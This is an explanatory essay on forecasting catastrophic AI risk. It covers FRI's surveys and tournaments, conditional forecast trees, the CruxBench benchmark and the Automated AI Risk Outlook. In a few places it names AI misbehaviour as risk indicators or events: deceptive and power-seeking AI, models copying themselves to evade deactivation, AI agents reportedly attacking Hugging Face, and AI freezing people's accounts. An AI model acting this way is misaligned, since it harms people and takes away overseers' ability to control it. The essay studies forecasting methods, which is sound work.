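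Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate reliably. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that in the institute's public survey, people who stated the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. A change of that size would turn 5% into one in 20 million. The reader thought that percentages draw people towards answers between 1 and 99. Another reader suspected that examples of very unlikely events would influence answers more than the format.

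An FRI employee replied that the effect was probably smaller among the experts, who mostly had views already, and the superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but added that forecasting low probabilities is "very little studied". The first reader answered, correctly, that even a much smaller effect would matter. The superforecaster who found administrative disempowerment so informative put extinction at 0.1%, administrative disempowerment at 0.5%, and extinction if it happened at 10%. If being asked for odds had led that person to put extinction at 1 in 10,000 and leave the other answers unchanged, the forecasts behind the highest rating for administrative disempowerment would have contradicted each other.

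One result from LEAP is more encouraging. The median expert's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. By 2050, the forecasts were 1% and 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall forecasts as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, which lie between those for the two scenarios, as they should. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the 2030 figures would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress and the 2050 figures a 25% chance. The close match may be luck, because medians don't have to combine in this way and progress could also be moderate, but the figures at least don't contradict one another.

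### Whether people change their minds as predicted

McCaslin and colleagues want a new survey once the 2030 questions have resolved, but that is still years away. Research on biological risk has already come close to such a test.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median respondent did not expect models to reach that level until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 had already reached it when the researchers ran the comparison, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

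If experts updated as they had predicted, their estimates should then have risen about fivefold. Results from a later panel hint that they did not. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely a similar outbreak was in 2028, one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline. But the earlier figures were medians for experts alone, while the later one was for the whole panel, including superforecasters, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone failed to update as predicted. Still, 1.5% would have been five times too high as a forecast of the later panel's median.

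The later study also surveyed the same people before and after a piece of evidence came out. The evidence was a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks trying to learn laboratory skills useful for reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had language models from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 27% of the people with language models to complete all three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. In the internet-only group, 6.6% did, compared with a forecast of 12%.

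All three groups of forecasters thought that more success by novices would mean a higher risk of an outbreak, so the novices' disappointing result should have lowered most forecasts. Of the 65 people who answered again three months after the first survey, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most of those who changed their forecast did so in the expected direction, but almost half of the 65 made no change. Some of those who made no change may have predicted the trial's result well or never thought the trial important.

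Before the trial ended, forecasters had also said how different results would change their forecasts of an outbreak. Parry and colleagues report how the group's forecasts changed overall, but not how each person's new forecast compared with the one they had given in advance for such a result. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether forecasters updated as they had said they would. The range of forecasts narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then people had also seen one another's answers, so the trial may not fully explain the change.

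Other repeated surveys show that forecasters change their minds about AI. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters expected AI to have more impact by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. But a rise alone can't show whether people changed their forecasts in the way they had predicted, because checking that requires a conditional forecast made beforehand.

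The events of 2026 would be an obvious test of whether forecasters update as they said they would. The indicators about deceptive AI and about shutting down a power-seeking AI both seem to have been met, though the second is more debatable. In 2023, FRI's superforecasters said on average that they would multiply their forecasts of extinction by 3.2 after the first and by 2.4 after the second. No repeat survey of them seems to have appeared since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. For the experts' views, FRI's September article still used LEAP figures from before the attack.

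Even a good repeat survey would need careful interpretation, because a conditional forecast is an average over all the ways an indicator could happen. A forecaster who says 3% may think a mild case is four times as likely as an alarming one, and expect to forecast 1% after the mild case and 11% after the alarming one. If the mild case happens and she forecasts 1%, she has updated as she expected to, even though her conditional forecast was 3%. A fair test would compare predicted and actual changes in forecasts over many indicators and many people.

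### Which forecasts came closer to the truth

The best evidence on accuracy comes from FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions between June and October 2022. The median expert gave human extinction from any cause by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either group, although participants could earn money by being persuasive.

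By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
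| Score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are not independent, because a general improvement in AI would raise all of them, so together they may be little stronger evidence than one result alone. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1.

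Forecasters still disagree about how to interpret such misses. The blog Astral Codex Ten, after conversations with FRI staff, reports that some experts see the recent underestimates as a single correlated failure, which need not continue. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method, starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting slightly, works badly for AI.

Over all 38 questions, the experts had no advantage. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts also expected more change in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were further off. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So the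 experts' better results on AI may be partly due to a general tendency to expect rapid change.

Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but not that it beat the trend formula.

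The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views deserved more trust, but so far this hasn't worked. Accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the long-term risks. One likely reason is that the short-run questions did not separate the people most worried about AI from those least worried. FRI's announcement reported that the two groups agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups give the same answers, the outcomes can't show which of them is right about extinction. A future tournament would need questions chosen because the groups expect different answers, such as whether METR will find that models can evade deactivation.

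In the tournament, people who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. But this only shows that they understood the other forecasters well, who could themselves be wrong.

Everyone underestimated AI on the tournament's tests, but most forecasters overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory trial. For people with language models, the superforecasters' median forecast of 16% was closest to the trial's result, and the virologists' 40% was furthest from it. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. Superforecasters may do better when a technology disappoints, and experts when it does not. If so, we couldn't tell from either group's record whom to believe about AI in 2050.

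These results also cover only a few years. McCaslin and colleagues note that most forecasting research measures accuracy over periods of up to two years. They cite one study in which experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates on some types of question even 25 years ahead, though they forecast much less accurately than over short periods.

None of this measures how accurate conditional forecasts are. Doing so requires many cases in which the indicator has happened and the final outcome is known, so it can't be done for extinction. FRI has tried conditional trees on baseball games, where the final outcome comes within hours, but it had not analyzed the results alongside the AI study when it published the trees report. Baseball could show whether people can do the task at all, but forecasters there can consult records of thousands of past games, while no AI catastrophe has yet occurred.

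### A good sign can be a poor target

A conditional forecast can also be accurate and still mislead anyone who wants to change the outcome. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American who asks whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes, because a bad economy might lead voters to elect the Democrats and then continue into 2027.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a slump before the vote. The Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if there is a slump and a 40% chance if there is not. Whoever wins, the economy in 2027 has a 70% chance of being bad if there was a slump and a 20% chance if there was not. The right forecast for a bad economy is then 53% if the Democrats win and about 33% if they lose, even though the election has no effect on the economy.

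A policy can also prevent an indicator of AI risk from being met without reducing the risk. FRI's skeptics would raise their forecast tenfold if METR reported that models could copy themselves and avoid deactivation. A government could prevent this report by closing METR, but the models would be just as capable and fewer people would know. A rule that limited AI-imposed account freezes to 364 days would stop anyone from meeting the asset criterion for administrative disempowerment, but an AI would still be able to freeze accounts.

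A sensible policy can even make a bad sign more likely. If regulators required better monitoring, developers would catch more power-seeking systems and shut them down. The indicator would then resolve "yes" sooner, even though the world had become safer. Officials should therefore use the indicator to learn about the danger, but judge a policy by its effect on the danger itself.

That requires a different forecast, of how much the risk would change if the government adopted the policy and everything else stayed the same. In one approach that Astral Codex Ten describes, forecasters add conditions, such as the state of the economy before the vote, until the policy is the only difference between two scenarios. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, and FRI thought even 16 were too laborious for its experts. AI forecasters could cover all 1,024, though they may still be worse at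 conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

The biosecurity survey came closer to a forecast that policymakers could use. Experts lowered their estimate from 1.5% to 0.4% assuming that developers adopt safeguards and that the law requires screening of synthetic genetic material. These measures may not cause all of that drop, since a world that passes such laws is probably more careful in other ways. In the Active Site trial, participants were randomly assigned access to language models, so the difference between the groups can measure the models' effect. But forecasters still had to use their own judgment to estimate the risk of an outbreak from novices' success in a laboratory.

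### Whether extinction probabilities belong in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base any policy on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026 because they thought such estimates influenced public debate more than ever.

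Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts the open release of AI models should be able to explain why to the public, because the restriction burdens the people and companies that would have used the models. A probability alone doesn't provide that explanation. If someone announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can justify a probability only with past cases, a theory, or personal judgment.

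Past cases are excellent for predicting coin tosses and good for predicting car accidents, though estimates for accidents might vary by 20% depending on the data. They are less useful for predicting whether a country will leave the euro, which a forecaster could compare with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

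A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an impact because physics describes how asteroids move. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record of forecasting elections is much evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

They do not object to forecasting in general, or to extinction forecasts as academic research, and Narayanan advises LEAP. FRI's own studies support much of their argument. The public's estimates changed a millionfold with the format of the question, and accuracy on 38 questions did not show whose long-run view was more credible.

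Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy is less conclusive. A government that leaves AI unrestricted also relies on a judgment that the risk is low enough to accept, and no set of past cases supports that judgment either. They put the burden of proof on the government because they think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who thinks AI developers are endangering others without their consent may reasonably put that burden on the developers.

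Indicators offer a way to use forecasts without settling this dispute. Karger and colleagues proposed their tournaments in 2022 partly because debates about distant risks tend to stall when nobody can weigh the competing claims. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, one group put the risk at 20% and the other at 0.12%. A minister can do little with those two numbers, but the participants also explained what they expected to see by 2030 and what it would mean to them. In 2030, anyone can check who was right about METR's finding. A government could announce in advance what it will require of developers if METR reports such abilities, and defend the rule by pointing to what the models can do, without claiming to know the probability of extinction.

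Tim Harford, a *Financial Times* columnist who is skeptical of such probabilities, accepts that smaller losses of life or money can be observed and that we may learn something about larger risks from them. He also describes a computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not consider whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. The forecast was accurate, but it did not help the company because it answered the wrong question. The purpose of the conditional tree is to choose better questions.

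Anyone who makes this reply concedes Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, because they give up the claim that a government can put 0.12% or 20% into a cost-benefit calculation. The reply also leaves a gap in the argument for indicators, because FRI used forecasts of extinction to decide which indicators were informative. If those forecasts were unreliable, FRI could have chosen the wrong indicators.

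If forecasters are wrong only about the overall level of risk, the error can have a modest effect on VOI. The superforecaster whose answers gave administrative disempowerment 25% of maximum VOI would still have given it 19% if both of their extinction forecasts had been ten times lower. The score depends much more on the relative risk, which was 100 for this forecaster. But no past cases or theory support that figure either, and nobody will know whether forecasters would change their minds as much as they said until the events they described happen.

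## Using language models to write indicators and forecast risk

FRI had to ask people how much an event would change their minds. *CruxBench*, released in September 2026 by researchers at the University of Chicago and FRI, tries to measure actual changes instead. A language model proposes an indicator for a question that people are betting on, and its score depends on how far the betting price moves when the indicator resolves.

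### How CruxBench scores an indicator

The ultimate questions come from Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events. If a bet that pays $1 costs 24 cents, traders as a group put the chance of the event at about 24%. The researchers began with 108,101 markets and kept 293. They dropped sports, cryptocurrency and weather, markets with less than $10,000 of trading, and periods when the price stayed within ten points of 0% or 100%.

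Each test has three steps:

1. A model reads up to ten news articles from before a chosen period of up to 30 days. It then proposes one yes-or-no indicator that should resolve within that period.
2. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, searches the news, decides whether the answer is "yes" or "no", and records when the evidence appeared. Another model checks the time.
3. The researchers compare the average price of the ultimate question in the 24 hours before that time with the average in the 24 hours after it.

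All the periods fall after September 1, 2025, so the models could not have memorized the outcomes. An indicator that nobody can judge scores zero, so vague questions bring no advantage. People who checked a sample of the second model's decisions agreed with both the answer and the timing in 92.6% of cases.

### Why one outcome is enough

An indicator's value of information is an average over both of its possible outcomes, but only one of them happens. In the flood example, the forecaster starts at 10% and would go to 28% with deep snow or 4% without it. If the snow is deep, Polymarket would show the price of a flood given deep snow, but never what the price would have been without it. It would also have no price for the snow itself, since nobody is betting on the model's new question.

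CruxBench gets around this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new probability has moved from an old one. For an old probability *p* and a new one *p*′, it is

KL = *p*′ log₂(*p*′ / *p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂((1 − *p*′) / (1 − *p*)).

The answer is in bits, and one bit is how much you learn from seeing the result of a fair coin flip. In the table, uncertainty means entropy, which is one bit at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

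| | Chance | New forecast | Fall in uncertainty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep snow | 25% | 28% | −0.386 bits | 0.184 bits |
| No deep snow | 75% | 4% | 0.227 bits | 0.037 bits |
| Weighted average | | 10% | 0.073 bits | 0.073 bits |

Deep snow makes the forecaster less certain, because 28% is closer to an even chance than 10% is. The KL divergence is positive either way, yet the two columns have the same average. To see why, write *H* for entropy and rearrange the formula:

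KL = −*H*(*p*′) − *p*′ log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*′) log₂(1 − *p*).

A coherent forecaster's new probabilities average to *p*, so the last two terms average to *H*(*p*). The whole expression therefore averages to the value of information, which is *H*(*p*) minus the average of *H*(*p*′).

One spring will give a score of either 0.184 or 0.037, but across hundreds of towns with similar odds, about a quarter would have deep snow and the average score would be close to 0.073. CruxBench can therefore estimate how informative a model's indicators are as a set, but not how informative any one of them was. Either column would work as an estimate, but the researchers chose the KL divergence because it varied less in most of their simulations.

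The method also requires the average market price after an indicator resolves to match the average price before, as it would for a coherent forecaster. The researchers checked 2,088 pairs of before-and-after prices, sorted into ten groups by the earlier price. In every group, the average later price was within one percentage point of the average earlier price.

### What the models scored

The researchers tested eight models, each with one indicator per question. They compared the models' scores with the average score for a randomly chosen moment and with the score for the best moment in each period, which is known only in hindsight.

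| | Average score (bits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.020 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.018 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 |
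| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 |

If a price starts at 50%, a score of 0.016 bits corresponds to a move of about seven percentage points. Choosing a time at random corresponds to a move of about five points, and choosing the best time in hindsight corresponds to about 21. No model could be expected to reach 21 points, because the largest moves often come from surprises.

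Only the top three models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and the researchers did not adjust for having tested eight models. With a Bonferroni correction, Gemini and GPT-5.4 would no longer have been significant, and Claude Opus 4.6 might not have been either. There is better evidence for the overall pattern, in which more capable models seem to propose more informative indicators. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 tests of AI ability. However, even good indicators are only a little better than picking a random moment to look at the price.

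### How the wording changed the score

In October 2025, thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, and Polymarket traders bet on whether any of the jewels would be back by December 31. On October 25, French authorities announced that they had arrested two suspects, and the price rose from about 24% to about 43%. Five models had proposed indicators that an arrest alone would satisfy, and each of these indicators scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's indicator required police to both arrest and charge someone. It scored only 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted to the arrests.

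Llama 3.1 8B generated a question about whether the authorities would recover a jewel by mid-November. They didn't, and the question scored 0.0002. But it may not have been a bad question, since a recovery would nearly have settled the bet. Suppose traders had thought a recovery 10% likely by then, and would have raised the price from 24% to 95% if it happened. Then the question's value of information would have been about 0.19 bits, more than any of the eight models' questions scored.

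The low score comes partly from chance and partly from how CruxBench measures price changes. When nothing happens, traders lower the price a little each day, and hardly any of that fall happens in the 24 hours after the deadline. About 64% of all indicators resolved "no" this way. CruxBench therefore probably undervalues indicators for which a "no" is informative, such as whether METR will find by 2030 that AI models can evade deactivation.

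Small differences in a question's wording also affect how it is judged. For a bet on whether the Korean pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025, Qwen3's question was whether their label would announce new group activities. Gemini's was almost the same but added examples, "such as a music release, fan event, or live performance". News that the group was returning was enough for a "yes" to Qwen3's question but not to Gemini's. Qwen3's question scored 0.502 bits and Gemini's scored 0.001.

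### Why the method does not transfer to AI catastrophe

There is no actively traded market on extinction from AI, and nobody could collect on a winning bet that it would happen. CruxBench compared Polymarket's prices with what later happened and found them fairly accurate, but nobody could check a market on extinction this way.

Low probabilities are also a problem. Metaculus users put extinction from AI at 1% or 2%, which would fail CruxBench's rule about prices near zero. If a market started at the skeptical superforecasters' 0.25% and an alarming event doubled the price, the KL divergence would be about 0.0014 bits. That is a fifth of the score for random timing on Polymarket, so ordinary price changes could easily hide a real reaction.

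CruxBench can score an indicator before the ultimate question resolves, but the indicator itself must resolve quickly. FRI's indicators have deadlines in 2030, 2050 or 2070, and news about many of them would emerge gradually rather than on a single day. If an AI system froze people's savings for a year, for example, traders would react when the freeze began, when the bank failed to fix it and when lawsuits started, and they would expect a "yes" long before the official resolution.

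Prices also move for reasons other than the indicator. CruxBench attributes the whole price change around an indicator's resolution to the indicator, although random timing alone scored almost half as much as the best model. A market on AI extinction would have reacted to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's response, and any other AI news that week. Without a suitable market, researchers who want to rank indicators of AI catastrophe still need a person or model to make the conditional forecasts.

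### Writing and checking questions automatically

Language models are already quite good at writing questions that someone can judge. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. AI agents searched the web and turned these into 14,073 rough questions, and other agents added precise resolution criteria. Separate agents then rated each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it. Keeping only the questions with the top rating on all three and removing duplicates left 1,499, about one in nine.

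Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro later looked up the answers. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 also gave a verdict. A human expert checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found four mistakes. Two were wrong answers, and two were questions that the system should have canceled because the required data did not exist. The Gemini agents would not have canceled any questions.

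From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. They put the share that needed canceling at 4%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The lower rate is encouraging, but they checked only 100 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%. In a separate review of 149 questions, expert forecasters accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

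All of these questions had deadlines within about three months. FRI's questions are much harder to automate, because many depend on an expert panel that does not yet exist. An agent looking for questions that an AI can certainly resolve would probably reject the one about extinction-level pathogens. If researchers used this filter, they could end up with many clear questions about company revenue and few about whether AI systems are safe.

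Breaking questions into smaller ones improved AI forecasters' Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132 on some of the 1,499 questions. A model could propose thousands of indicators, but someone would still have to work out which ones matter for extinction.

### Can AI systems make conditional forecasts?

An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as Claude or ChatGPT inside a program that guides it through research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one, made by FutureSearch, how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7% and gave its reasons, one of which was that more than 200 viruses cause colds.

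The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports that an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting ability. But ForecastBench does not show whether a model can make conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another. FRI tested this about a year ago and found that AI systems then did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, which reports the result from conversations with FRI staff, the models did not seem to fully understand what a conditional forecast was. The staff expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse at conditional forecasting than top superforecasters, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. A new test should give a better answer in a few months.

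CruxBench provides some newer evidence, although its researchers were asking a different question. They gave three smaller models each market question, first alone and then with one indicator and its eventual answer. Indicators from Claude Opus 4.6 improved the models' average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176, and indicators from all eight models helped at least slightly. So AI forecasters can use a condition to improve their forecasts. But each condition had come true, and nobody could score what the models would have forecast given the opposite outcome. The comparison also included no human forecasters.

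Indicators with higher scores tended to help more, but the correlation of 0.65 was not statistically significant. With only eight models, it would have to exceed about 0.71. GPT-5.4's indicators had the third-highest score but helped only modestly. Many of its most successful ones were about public announcements, which can move a price without providing much evidence about the final outcome.

FRI is also studying whether AI systems can forecast the effects of a decision. It uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game and replay it many times with and without a change to one decision, then compare the outcomes to measure the effect of that change. They can't replay the arrival of advanced AI, but the game may show whether models can distinguish events that cause an outcome from events that only predict it.

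Like people, AI systems have underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics before the end of the year. The blog counts this as another miss. FRI's staff say that telling a model to assume faster AI progress did not fix the problem, because the model raised its forecasts on every question about AI without really working out what would follow from that assumption.

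### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now publishes AI systems' forecasts of catastrophe in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, which began in September 2026. Harford associates the project with Philip Tetlock. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale (FRI, 2026).

The project uses the four eligible models with the highest ECI scores, but only one from each model family. At the launch, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. FRI publishes each model's forecasts and their median. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of humanity. This table compares the forecasts of September 10 with those of LEAP's human experts:

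| | AI catastrophe: AIRO | AI catastrophe: LEAP experts | Any cause: AIRO | Any cause: LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The AI models gave about three times the experts' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050. They hardly differed from the experts on other dangers, since subtracting the AI figure from the total leaves roughly 2.5 percentage points for the models and 2.2 for the experts. The models' figures for 2050 and 2100 are close to the 5% and 10% that LEAP's experts gave when they assumed rapid AI progress, so the models' forecasts may be based on faster progress than the experts expect.

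For 2050, the individual forecasts ran from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), and the median implies that the other two were both between 4.5% and 7.5%. This agreement is weak evidence that the forecasts are right, because all four models come from two companies, were probably trained on much of the same text, and can find the same human forecasts online.

AIRO also asks about smaller losses. Harford describes a scale that starts at a billion pounds or a thousand lives and ends with the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. Illness or economic damage of equivalent size also counts, so one threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

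The scale includes smaller losses because people can observe them. If the models forecast a 20% chance that AI will cause a certain loss within a year, and such losses happen in most years, FRI will know that the models are underestimating the danger. A forecaster who is reliable on the lower levels may deserve more trust on the higher ones.

How much more trust is warranted depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Going from a thousand deaths to a tenth of humanity takes almost six tenfold increases. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an AI disaster with at least a thousand deaths. If each tenfold increase in deaths halves the probability, the chance of losing a tenth of humanity is about 0.8%. If each increase instead cuts the probability to 30% of its previous value, the chance is about 0.04%, roughly a twentieth as much. Telling these two patterns apart would take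 data from dozens of disasters.

The smaller losses may also follow a different pattern from the largest one. AIRO's questions about AI incidents count cumulative harm, so a thousand frauds that cost $220 million each would reach the $220 billion threshold. A steady rise in fraud would be weak evidence about whether an AI might try to kill a large part of humanity. The scale would be more informative if FRI could compare small and large harms with the same cause, such as AI systems acting against their developers' instructions. AIRO forecasts misalignment incidents separately, which is a step in that direction.

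Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) also applies to AI forecasters. ForecastBench results cannot show that a model's skill extends to forecasting a catastrophe in 2050.

AIRO makes it much easier to check how forecasts of catastrophe change with an indicator. FRI asks each model to forecast the highest ECI score in six months' time, and then to forecast catastrophe on the assumption that AI does better or worse than expected. The median forecast of the score for March 10, 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score that it thought had only a 25% chance of being exceeded, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. FRI's staff had previously seen models raise every forecast about AI because a question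 mentioned faster progress, and that may have happened here.

In March 2027, FRI could run the same four models again with the latest news and see whether their forecasts had changed as they predicted. It would not have to persuade experts to come back, though it would need the companies to keep the old models available. It could also run each model several times to find out how much the answers vary by chance. This matters because AIRO's forecast for 2050 was 6% at the launch, but Harford gave it as less than 5% on September 23, less than two weeks later. The public dashboard alone can't show whether the models update as predicted, because FRI replaces models when more capable ones appear, so a change in the median could come from the new models as easily as from the news.
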